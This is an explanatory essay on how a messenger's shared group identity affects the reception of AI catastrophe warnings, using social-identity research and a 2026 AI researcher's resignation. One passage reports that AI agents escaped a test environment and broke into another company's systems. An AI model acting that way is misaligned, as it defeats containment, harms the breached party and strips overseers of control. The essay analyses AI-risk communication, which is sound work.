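# Which Messengers Count as In-Group for Different Audiences of AI Warnings

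## Why a researcher's warning about AI can come from an insider or an outsider

People often give more weight to a warning when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own. Social psychologists call the people a listener sees as "us" in a given situation the in-group, and those the listener sees as "them" the out-group. The same speaker can therefore be in-group for one listener and out-group for another. AI warnings, as the term is used here, are public claims that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of human control or human extinction. Many of the people who make these claims do technical research in machine learning (ML), the field behind today's AI systems, so other ML researchers see them as colleagues but most of the population sees them as outsiders.

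On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). His readers could include an ML researcher, a conservative voter, a churchgoer and a legislative aide.

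The ML researcher works at a university. She has trained models herself and may have met some of Coxon's co-workers at conferences, so she can easily see him as a fellow researcher. But she can also divide her field into smaller groups and place him among the safety-minded staff of one San Francisco company, whose outlook she doesn't share.

The conservative voter can find two quite different descriptions of Coxon by conservative writers. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) treated the resignation as the launch of an anti-tech campaign of the kind "leftists" run. The column is evidence of how a conservative can classify Coxon, not of what Coxon did. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* took the warning seriously and appealed to readers as people who want to conserve "our values, our institutions, our present way of life". After reading that essay,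 the voter might well see Coxon as on his own side.

To the churchgoer, Coxon may look like a secular technologist from a world she finds strange, or like a man who made sacrifices to follow his conscience. But she may never see his posts. On 14 September, the Christian broadcaster CBN News reported the warning under a headline that used his words, *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026). The messenger here is the person or body to whom the audience attributes a warning. If she attributes this one to CBN or her pastor, then that is the messenger, and her opinion of Coxon hardly matters.

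A legislative aide sorts people by office, party and stake. Coxon holds no office and speaks for no voters, so to the aide he is at most a useful witness. But Fortune's business editor, Lichtenberg (2026), reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". For an aide in Cruz's office, much the same warning now comes from the aide's own boss as well as from Coxon.

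How a listener classifies Coxon can change. It depends on what comes to mind at the time and how well each classification matches what the listener sees and expects (psychologists speak of salience and fit).

### Why dissenters do better among colleagues

The usual reason for expecting ML researchers to persuade other ML researchers comes from work on minority influence, the study of how a few dissenters change a larger group's mind. In Serge Moscovici's experiments of the late 1960s, two planted participants called blue slides green. When they did so consistently, the other participants also answered "green" a small share of the time.

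Later researchers added that dissenters tend to persuade more when the majority counts them as in-group. The social psychologist William Crano explained this with what he called a leniency contract. Members of a group want to hold it together, so they hear out one of their own without attacking the speaker. They may not change their minds on the point itself, but because they listened instead of arguing back, their views on related questions can shift, and their view on the original one sometimes follows later. An outsider with the same argument rarely gets that hearing, because listeners can dismiss the disagreement as ignorance or hostility.

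If audiences trust insiders more, alarmed ML researchers would have an advantage within ML. When a philosopher argues that a trained system might pursue goals its designers never chose, a sceptical engineer can answer that the philosopher has never trained one. That answer doesn't work against someone who trains them for a living, so the sceptic has to find a fault in the argument, or at least wonder why a competent colleague believes it.

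The theory has limits. A group can decide that a dissenter was never really a member, only a "doomer" who writes code. The theory also concerns minorities, and it is no longer obvious that people alarmed about AI are a minority inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to audiences outside the field. A nurse or a county commissioner does not belong to the ML profession, so Coxon's membership in it doesn't make him a dissenter from within their group. He may still be an insider to them through nationality, politics, faith, or a shared dislike of large technology companies, so anyone assessing whether he counts as an insider has to consider each audience separately.

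### What 28 researchers liked in 2022

In a small study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) surveyed an audience for whom ML researchers are plainly in-group. They gave introductory material on AI safety to randomly selected researchers who had published at three leading ML conferences in 2021. The respondents rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Gates and Burns report 28 respondents for most items and 29 or 30 for some.

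Respondents most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor. Next came a talk by Gates and an essay by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. Respondents tended not to like the essays by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a philanthropic foundation, and liked those by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith even less, though both writers were popular among people already worried about AI. In written comments, respondents asked to hear from AI researchers, wanted empirical evidence, and objected to philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

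This fits the minority-influence account only loosely. The items all differed in author, content and style, so a respondent who preferred Steinhardt to Carlsmith may have been responding to the name, the technical detail or the thesis. One reader of the study proposed fixing this by keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that the team had the money, time or access to researchers to run such a test.

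The ratings also measured how much respondents liked what they read, and nobody measured whether any of them took the danger more seriously afterwards. Most of Steinhardt's four-post series is about how AI systems change as they grow, and the risks come up only in part of the last post. As another reader pointed out, an article that had nothing to do with AI risk could have won.

Shared profession alone would not predict this ranking. Gates was not an AI researcher, yet respondents rated Gates's talk above material from Schulman and Russell, who were. The talk reported on a survey of ML researchers and addressed their objections, which suggests that knowing an audience can make up for not belonging to it. Respondents also knew that Gates was running the survey, though Gates doubted that this changed much, since they criticised freely. The safest reading is that in 2022 a few dozen ML researchers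 preferred safety material written in the language of their own field.

People also change groups. Schulman, Bowman and Carlsmith all signed a public statement by AI company employees in July 2026, and Carlsmith signed as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. A researcher who dismissed him as a philosopher four years earlier might now have to consider him a colleague.

### Identity, expertise, independence and money

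Shared identity with the audience is one of four things about a messenger that can affect how a warning is received. The others are expertise, independence from the organisations under discussion, and a financial interest in what happens. These three bear mainly on trust, the belief that a messenger is competent, honest and well-intentioned. Trust and shared membership often occur together, but either can exist without the other. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 ML researchers, who placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They placed only moderate trust in most Western technology companies, which employ much of their own profession, and low trust in Facebook. Similarly, a poll in which the public rates AI scientists as trustworthy does not show that the public sees them as "us".

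Coxon's case helps keep the four apart. He has real expertise, though he is less senior than several people who had already said much the same. He is also fairly independent, since Anthropic no longer employs him. Some who stayed at the company agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was "correct", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making systems far more capable than people act as intended. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction.

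Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which a cynic could cite as a financial motive. But he has also floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity.

Forgoing his shares cannot make Coxon an insider. *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), a PJ Media column, accused the heads of the AI companies of preaching doom to advertise their products, freeze out competitors and escape legal liability. Giving up equity answers that kind of charge, but the objection to Coxon in the same outlet was that he was a leftist, which giving up equity does not address.

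Expertise can also conflict with independence, because the people who know a company's systems best usually work for it. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former lab employees described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public" and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

### Who has been warning

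The people who issued AI warnings in 2025 and 2026 combine these qualities in different proportions.

Academics were the familiar messengers of AI warnings. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. An academic can offer expertise without a company salary, although academics can also work in industry. Dawn Song, for example, is both a professor at Berkeley and a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

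Clergy and other religious leaders signed the same call. Their case is nearly the opposite of Coxon's, because they have little technical authority but share a religious identity with their own congregations.

The heads of AI labs became prominent sources of warnings in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. These men know the technology and its state inside their companies, and they have a larger financial stake in it than almost anyone. Both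 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which The American Conservative gave as a reason to question, but not dismiss, such claims. Altman then postponed OpenAI's offering until 2027, citing safety, so the warnings do not always serve the companies' financial interests.

Current employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The list included 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI,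 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so this was not a revolt of the workforce against management. The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. Schulman hoped that the labs would design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. It is hard to imagine a stronger in-group signal for ML researchers, who would know many of the names on such a list, though a voter would recognise very few.

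Coxon's name is on it as well. Six weeks later he had gone from employee to departing employee, and his audience had grown enormously. Lichtenberg put the views of Coxon's post above 100 million within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. Seniority does not explain the difference. Lichtenberg credited timing, since the public had by then turned against data centres. He cautioned that the reach of Coxon's post does not by itself make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

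Politicians were the last group to speak up, and many did. Early in September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a joint statement by the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who urged the labs to coordinate on pacing development. Later that month Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton pressed Democrats to treat AI as a national security crisis, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "HOAX". Politicians have little technical expertise, but millions of listeners can tell from a politician's party whether the speaker is one of theirs.

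People disagree about how much a messenger's group identity should matter when choosing who delivers a warning. One view is that the situation determines which of a listener's many group identities counts, so nobody is permanently an insider. Others hold that each audience needs a messenger from its own group, such as a pastor for a congregation or a Republican for Republicans. The most sceptical position is that evidence and events, such as a break-in by runaway AI agents, influence people more than the messenger's identity does.

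## The view that the situation decides which group identity counts

The churchgoer who hears about Coxon from CBN is also an American, and she may be a mother, a nurse and a Republican. Coxon would count as an insider in some of these groups and an outsider in others. In the 1980s the social psychologist John Turner and his colleagues, among them Penelope Oakes and later Alexander Haslam, developed self-categorization theory to explain how one identity comes to guide a person's judgement at a given moment. They argued that the identity that counts changes with the comparison the listener is making.

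The theory grew out of experiments from the early 1970s in which Henri Tajfel sorted people into groups on meaningless criteria (Hornsey, 2008). Participants still favoured their own group when they handed out rewards. If people identify with a group this easily, they have many possible groups to identify with, and Turner wanted to know which one they would use. He distinguished three levels of identity, which *Connecting groups and behaviours* lists as human, social and personal. So a listener can judge a warning as a human being, as a member of some smaller group, or as an individual with her own tastes and history.

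Turner's group described social identities as being "switched on", usually at the expense of personal identity. The political psychologist Leonie Huddy objected that the two are too entangled to work this way, and that members of the same group identify with it to different degrees. *Being one of us* agrees with her and treats personal and social identity as two ends of a continuum. Two Republicans may therefore react differently to the same reminder that they are Republicans.

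Group identity affects persuasion through group norms. Once an identity is active, people look to the group for how to think and act, and adopt what they take to be its typical opinions. Haslam, Oakes and colleagues tested part of this on 132 people in *Social identity salience and the emergence of stereotype consensus*, and found that those who were thinking of themselves as group members agreed more about what their group was like. A speaker who seems typical of a group can tell listeners what "we" believe about AI, but only while those listeners are thinking of themselves as members of that group.

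### Accessibility, fit and the meta-contrast ratio

Oakes argued that an identity becomes salient when it is accessible and a good fit for the situation. Accessibility is how readily a person uses the identity, which depends on habit, its importance to her, and recent reminders. *The retail brand personality—Behavioral outcomes framework*, a marketing paper that borrows her definitions, gives gender and race as examples of categories that are almost always accessible. A churchgoer's faith is presumably more accessible on Sunday morning than in a meeting about her pension.

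Fit has two parts. Comparative fit is how well a division into groups matches the differences the listener sees. Normative fit is whether those differences match what she expects of the groups. If she sees nurses and software engineers disagree about AI, dividing them by profession has comparative fit. It also has normative fit if the engineers are the enthusiasts, as she expected.

Turner and his colleagues measured comparative fit with the meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between a group's members and outsiders divided by the average difference among its members. A high ratio means that members differ much more from outsiders than from one another. On this view, the listener favours the grouping with the highest ratio.

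In an invented example, a listener compares an ML researcher who warns about AI, two ordinary citizens and two technology executives. She scores each from 0 to 10, first on support for restricting AI and then on faith in technology.

| Topic | Researcher | Citizens | Executives | Ratio with the researcher among the citizens | Ratio with the researcher among the executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
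| Support for restricting AI | 8 | 7, 6 | 2, 1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Faith in technology | 8 | 3, 4 | 9, 9 | 1.2 | 7.75 |

On support for restrictions, the first row, the researcher clearly belongs with the citizens. When the researcher is grouped with them, the six differences between that group and the executives are 6, 7, 5, 6, 4 and 5, which average 5.5. The differences within the group are 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.33, so the ratio is 5.5 divided by 1.33, or 4.1. When the researcher is grouped with the executives instead, the average difference is 3.8 between the groups and 4.7 within the researcher's group, so the ratio is only 0.8.

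When the topic is faith in technology, the researcher fits better with the executives. He scores 8 again, but now the executives are at 9 and the citizens at 3 and 4, so grouping him with the executives gives 7.75 and grouping him with the citizens gives 1.2. Only the topic has changed, not the researcher or anyone's opinion of him. A warning that opens by praising the technology could therefore lead listeners to group its author with the executives before he gets to the danger.

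The positions of the other people being compared matter too. Suppose the executives come to favor restrictions and score 8 and 7 on the first topic. The researcher's ratio with the citizens falls to 0.6, and the ratio with the executives rises to 1.75. Something like this may have happened in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman said they wanted to slow down. A researcher who had stood out from the heads of the labs by calling for restraint now sounded more like them. Normative fit might limit this effect, though. Citizens who expect executives to oppose regulation may suspect a sales tactic, as the PJ Media columnist did, and keep treating the two kinds of warning as different.

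### Who else is in the room

In *Perceiving people as group members*, Oakes, Turner and Haslam (1991) varied the two kinds of fit. Participants watched arts and science students discuss university life. In some versions everyone agreed, in others one student disagreed with the rest, and in others the arts students disagreed with the science students. The experimenters also varied whether the opinions were the ones people expected from each faculty. Viewers were most likely to explain a student's opinion by her faculty when the discussion split along faculty lines in the expected direction. This is good evidence that fit affects how observers explain what someone says, but weaker evidence about influence, since nobody was trying to persuade the viewers.

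David and Turner (1999), in *Studies in self categorization and minority conversion*, studied a case closer to that of the alarmed researcher, a dissenting minority inside a group, in two settings. In the intragroup setting, people compared members of the group only with one another, so a dissenter stood out. In the intergroup setting, a rival group was also in view, which made the dissenter seem closer to the other members. They found that the minority had more influence in this second setting.

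If that carries over to ML, colleagues should be more receptive to a researcher who wants AI development restricted when they are also thinking about an outside opponent of the field. At a specialist conference with nobody else to compare him with, they would see him as the extremist. Crano's leniency contract supposes that the majority counts the dissenter as one of its own, and David and Turner's result suggests that this depends partly on who else the members have in mind.

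The people present can also affect how someone judges an outsider. In *Facilitation of outgroup stereotypes by enhanced ingroup identity* (1991), subjects assessed a member of another group in front of members of their own group, in front of experts, or with no audience. They relied more on stereotypes and rated the outsider as more typical of the other group when their own group was watching. So a congregation that hears a San Francisco technologist together in church might see him as more of an outsider than each member would have at home. This small extrapolation from the study runs against the common idea that the best place to reach religious people is a religious meeting.

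### Reminders of party and parenthood

The best-reported experiments concern climate change in Australia. By early 2013, the Labor government had put a price on carbon and the conservative opposition had promised to scrap it. In *It's political*, Unsworth and Fielding (2014) reported one experiment on 126 university students and a second on adults from an online panel, 646 of whom they included in the analysis. About half the participants wrote three words describing supporters of each side of politics, then picked the side they supported most. The words were often rude; one participant called the left "uneducated mungbean hippies". This group then read a paragraph about the parties' climate policies before answering the climate questions, while the control group went straight to the questions.

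All participants estimated what percentage of climate change humans cause. Right-wing students gave an average of about 40% after the political exercise and 64% without it. In the larger sample, the averages were 36% and 45%. (The article reports each pair of numbers the other way round, which contradicts its own account of the result, so the labels were probably swapped.) The exercise had little effect on left-wing participants in either experiment. In the second, right-wing participants who had done the exercise were also more likely to say the government was doing too much about climate change. The two sides' views on the carbon price moved further apart, but neither side's shift was statistically significant on its own.

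Two features of the design make the effect hard to attribute to identity alone. The paragraph on party policy told people where their side stood, so they may have been responding to what they learned about its position. Unsworth and Fielding also dropped participants who failed to supply the three words for each side, a task only the treatment group had. After these exclusions and a few for careless answers, the treatment group in the second experiment shrank from 401 to 315, while the control group went from 335 to 331. People who can't describe either party's supporters probably care less about politics, so the remaining treatment group was probably more partisan than the control group even before the treatment.

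Even taken at face value, the reminder accounts for only part of the divide. In the second experiment, the gap between left and right was about 20 points without the reminder and 31 points with it, so about two-thirds of the gap was there without any mention of politics. Turner's followers could reply that party identity is always somewhat accessible to Australians who are thinking about climate change. That may well be true, but then the situation has little effect on which identity counts.

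Unsworth and Fielding also warned that a survey that asks people about their politics before asking about climate change may exaggerate how far apart the parties are, and that newspapers then report the exaggerated figure as what each side believes. Polls about AI could have the same fault. The researchers also suggested linking climate change to identities such as parent or grandparent, whose norms include caring about future generations.

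Samara Klar, a political scientist at the University of Arizona, studied how parenthood competes with party identity in *The Influence of Competing Identity Primes on Political Preferences* (2013). She recruited Democrats who had children, reminded them of one or both identities, and measured their opinions on issues where the two can conflict. Reminders that described a threat to the group changed opinions more than plain reminders did. In her summary for general readers, Klar warns that telling people why their group is under threat may have little effect, or may make them withdraw, if another identity they care about seems equally threatened.

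This applies directly to AI warnings, which are almost always about threats. A campaign might address a software developer as a parent whose children could die. But he may also be thinking as a worker whose income depends on the AI boom, and a proposal to halt development threatens that income. Klar's finding suggests that the appeal to parenthood could then have no visible effect. An opponent can therefore answer a warning without disputing the danger, by reminding people of something else they stand to lose.

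### Widening the group

Speakers who don't share a narrow identity with their audience often appeal to a broader one that includes them both, such as nationality or shared humanity. Psychologists call this a superordinate identity. For example, an ML researcher who isn't Baptist can address a Baptist audience as a fellow American.

Transue (2007), in *Identity Salience, Identity Acceptance, and Racial Policy Attitudes*, tested the national version in a survey experiment. He asked some respondents how close they felt to their own racial or ethnic group and others how close they felt to other Americans, then asked both groups about a tax increase to pay for education. Making American identity salient raised support for the tax, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on how far respondents accepted the identity he offered them. In *Does a common ingroup identity reduce intergroup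 threat?*, Democrats and Republicans likewise felt less threatened by each other, and more positive toward each other, when researchers made their shared American identity salient.

The two studies show that a wider identity can soften attitudes towards the other side and towards a policy that benefits that side. They do not show that it makes people believe a warning, because neither involved a speaker with an unwelcome message.

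An appeal to national identity can also exclude people, as when President Trump set Americanism against effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind many early AI warnings. The political scientist Deborah Schildkraut found that American identity can increase trust and a sense of obligation, but can also lead to resentment of people who seem to depart from it. A foreign-born researcher who opens with "as Americans" may prompt listeners to question whether he is American.

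Appealing to a wider group also causes trouble when people care about the smaller groups within it. Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, studied humanities and maths-science students at the same university. In their first experiment, with 178 participants, students showed the most bias when the experimenters stressed only the shared university identity, and the least when both the university and the subject areas were salient. People who hear only what they share with a rival may feel that their own group is disappearing. This evidence suggests that a speaker does better to say "as Christians and as Americans" than to talk as if religion made no difference.

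Humanity is the widest group a messenger can appeal to, but most such appeals offer no outsiders to compare it with. A warning about loss of human control does, because it sets people against machines. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reported six studies with 3,312 participants in total. Reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice against other races and religions, apparently because they felt more like members of a common human group. It is unclear whether the same shift would make anyone trust an ML researcher, since ML researchers build the machines.

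The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, is the clearest attempt to widen the group in this way. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The short text mentioned lost livelihoods and civil liberties, national security and human extinction, so people from quite different camps could each find something in it that worried them. In terms of the ratio, Bannon and Rice are close together when the topic is restricting superintelligence and far apart on nearly anything else.

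The signatures don't show that the statement persuaded anyone. The people who signed may have held the opinion for years, and the organisers approached many of the prominent ones because they expected them to agree. The total also doesn't measure how many readers the names won over or put off. Bannon's name could reassure a conservative and alarm a liberal. Measuring the effect would require showing the statement to randomly chosen readers with only Bannon's name, only Rice's, both, or neither, and then comparing their views on superintelligence.

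Signing the same statement doesn't make people members of one group either. Bannon's listeners may approve of the statement while still seeing Rice as an opponent they agree with on this issue. Their approval would help the campaign, but it wouldn't be a shared identity in Turner's sense.

### Can the theory predict which identity will count?

The worked example gives a definite answer for each topic because the topic was chosen first, but a real listener may compare people on restricting AI, on faith in technology, or on some mixture of the two. If the differences on both topics are added with equal weight, the researcher is narrowly grouped with the citizens, with a ratio of 2.0 against 1.7. If faith in technology gets 60% of the weight, he is grouped with the executives, by 2.0 to 1.8. Accessibility should determine the weights, but Turner's group offered no formula for combining it with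 fit. Without one, an analyst who learns afterwards that listeners rejected the researcher can always say that they must have been thinking about technology.

Psychologists have debated this in much simpler cases. Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske held that a category stands out when it is rare in a group, as when one woman sits on a committee of men. Oakes held that rarity matters only if it helps the category fit. Biernat and Vescio, in *Still another look at the effects of fit and novelty*, reexamined their own data on how people judge Black and white individuals in mixed groups. Participants rated a Black person more extremely when he was the only Black member of the group, as Taylor and Fiske predicted. The memory results were consistent with Oakes's account but didn't show which account was right.

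The novelty and fit accounts imply different advice for a lone ML researcher on a panel of politicians. If novelty drives salience, the audience will see him as a technologist whatever he says. If fit does, he can avoid that by saying things people don't expect technologists to say.

In survey experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, Republicans became less willing to support redistribution when the questions stressed that the disease fell hardest on Black and Hispanic communities. By March 2021, the same framing no longer affected their answers. Ali, an economist, explains this after the fact by arguing that the 2020 election had made partisanship salient, so Republicans already had a party answer to the question. This explanation fits self-categorization theory, but the theory could also fit several other results, including the opposite one, since a salient party identity might just as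 easily have made Republicans more responsive to a racial framing.

A fair test needs a measure of salience that doesn't depend on the outcome. *ASIA* (Automated Social Identity Assessment) is an attempt to measure salience from writing style. People write somewhat differently when they are thinking as parents than when they are thinking as feminists, for instance, and software can detect the difference. In principle, researchers could collect a few sentences from each listener and estimate which identity was active before playing the warning. No study of AI messengers has done this.

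The view is also circular in a way that matters more for campaigners than for psychologists. In the first row of the example, the researcher joins the citizens because he already agrees with them about restricting AI. If a listener counts people as in-group because they share her opinion, shared identity can't have led her to that opinion. *Public division about climate change rooted in conflicting socio-political identities* found that American climate believers and sceptics had separate social identities, with their own beliefs and emotions, which predicted how far they would act for their side. Opinions about AI could become identities in the same way, dividing people into "doomers" and enthusiasts. To reach an enthusiast, the researcher would have to get him to make the comparison on some other ground, such as country, trade or family, and keep him thinking in those terms while talking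 about AI.

The theory works better when researchers fix the topic and the comparison group beforehand, as Oakes, Turner and Haslam did. It may therefore be useful for a speech to a known audience. An organiser can decide who else is on the platform and what the first question will be, although she can't control what listeners discuss afterwards.

### How long reminders last, and the 2026 trial

Unsworth and Fielding measured opinions minutes after their exercise and described the effect as one on "momentary" attitudes. The drop among right-leaning participants also shrank from about 24 points in the student sample to 9 in the larger, more varied one. Neither they nor Transue showed that reminding people of a group identity still affected their opinions a month later.

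The longer-term evidence on group identification is discouraging. In *Superordinate Identities and Minority Solidarity*, Bu (2026) surveyed Asian, Black and Latino Americans in two three-wave panel studies to test whether identifying as American, or as a person of colour, changed their views on policies that help minorities. She found no consistent effects over time for either identity, and so no evidence that identification changed typical adults' views. This doesn't refute Turner, because a person's standing identification with a group differs from how salient that group is in a given situation. But it does count against the hope that repeated appeals to a shared nationality will eventually change opinion.

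A short-lived effect might still be useful to the organiser of a one-off vote or a hearing. But people who warn about AI are mostly asking for something longer, such as years of support for costly regulation, and opponents will be supplying their own reminders during that time.

One registered trial applies the idea to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) plans to recruit 600 to 800 people online and ask them what they expect AI to do. Wang will then randomly assign them to identify with an economic group and reflect on experiences associated with it, to do the same for a cultural group, or to do neither. Afterwards, all participants will divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences of AI, and say how far they support policies on economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

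The trial is due to end on 1 November 2026 and has not reported results. With 800 participants, it has a good chance of detecting a difference between two conditions of at least 0.24 standard deviations. But people who identify with opposing groups may move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, as left and right could have done in Australia. Wang calculates that the effect would have to be about 0.49 standard deviations for the trial to detect that pattern, or 0.56 with 600 participants. A rough calculation from Unsworth and Fielding's published figures puts the equivalent effect in their larger experiment at a little over 0.4. A null result in Wang's trial would therefore not rule out an effect as big as the Australian one.

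The design includes no speaker, and none of the listed outcomes concerns extinction or loss of control. If the economic reflection leads people to give more to job retraining, that would show that the active identity changes which consequences of AI they care about. It would not show whether a union member who has just been thinking about his trade is more willing to believe Coxon.

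## The view that each audience needs a messenger from its own group

A campaigner who wants a union member to take Coxon's warning seriously could find another union member to deliver it, without trying to change the listener's state of mind. An identity-matched messenger is a speaker chosen because he or she shares a group identity with the audience. People who favour this approach think a listener's main loyalties are stable enough to plan around, though Turner's followers would add that these loyalties are more active at some times than at others.

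### Why a shared group might help

Most people can't check a claim about advanced AI, so they judge the person making it and want to know what he stands to gain. Suppose an electrician who earns good money wiring data centres tells his union branch that AI development should slow down. Unlike a professor making the same proposal, he would lose work along with his colleagues, and they know it, so they have little reason to think he has overlooked the cost.

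The electrician also gives his colleagues some idea of what electricians think about AI, which matters most when the subject is new and they have no settled opinion. *Cultural Advocacy of HPV Vaccine* (2007), a blog post about a vaccination experiment, similarly argued that advocates tend to pile up evidence from people whose only authority is their technical training, while ordinary people believe the experts who seem to share their values.

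Agreeing with an outsider can also be awkward. A churchgoer who repeats a San Francisco researcher's warning may have to explain to her friends why she has taken his side. If she heard it from a deacon, she can repeat it without seeming to have changed sides. This is probably the strongest part of the case, because better evidence wouldn't remove the awkwardness. It also affects people who already believe the warning in private, and a campaign for regulation needs them to speak up.

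### Four professors and a vaccine

The experiment behind that blog post concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. American health officials had recommended vaccinating girls at 11 or 12, and states were fighting over whether to make the vaccine compulsory. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people's reactions to arguments about the vaccine depended on the values of the person making them.

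They placed 1,538 American adults on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Of these, 254 rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read a short argument for universal vaccination and a short argument against it, attributed only to two "opposing policy experts". The remaining 1,032 read the same two texts, each with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books.

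The supposed authors were four fictional professors, all white men at major universities, whose book titles indicated their outlook. One had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another *People Before Profit!* The researchers randomly attributed the two arguments to two of the four professors, then calculated how much closer each participant's values were to the opponent's than to the supporter's.

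The table gives their estimates for two contrasting types of participant, on a four-point scale where a higher score means more perceived risk relative to benefit.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Like-minded professor on the side the reader leaned towards | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
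| Both professors equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Like-minded professor on the side the reader leaned against | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

When the professors swapped sides, the gap fell from 0.83 to 0.16, the same gap as among people who had read nothing. That is a large change for a photograph and four book titles to produce. For a typical reader, though, switching from the most to the least favourable pair of professors changed the score by only about a third of a point, whereas reading the two unattributed arguments had raised the average by half a point. The near-perfect symmetry between the two types comes partly from the statistical model, which used a single estimate of the messenger's effect for everyone.

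The design held the text and the professors' status constant, so neither explains the result. Surprise alone doesn't explain it either. When the professors swapped sides, both argued against the position expected of them, so any benefit from surprise should have gone to both arguments. Surprise could still have added to a like-minded professor's persuasiveness.

The book titles are a bigger problem because one professor's list included *Stop Treating Us Like Infants: Why Government Shouldn't Tell Adults What to Do*, which is itself nearly an argument about compulsory vaccination. The researchers also did not report whether participants saw any of these men as "us". They measured how close people's values were, and acknowledged that they could not say how or why this closeness affected credibility.

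### Party leaders and a Christian scientist

Pink and colleagues (2021) tested real, well-known messengers in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*. A party cue is information that a party or its leader supports or opposes a position. They randomly assigned 1,480 Republicans to see endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccine from prominent Republicans, including a video of Donald Trump; a Democratic endorsement, including a video of Joe Biden; or no endorsement. Among unvaccinated participants, those who saw the Republican endorsements reported vaccination intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement and 5.7% higher than those who saw none.

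This experiment does not isolate the effect of shared identity. Trump and Biden gave different speeches, and Republicans saw Trump as the most important politician in the country as well as a fellow Republican. His endorsement may also have surprised people who associated his party with doubts about the vaccine. James Druckman, one of the researchers, told Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed the Republican cues "because they would do what they were told". If so, the experiment measured the effect of party leaders' authority, and an ordinary Republican with the same message might have had much less effect.

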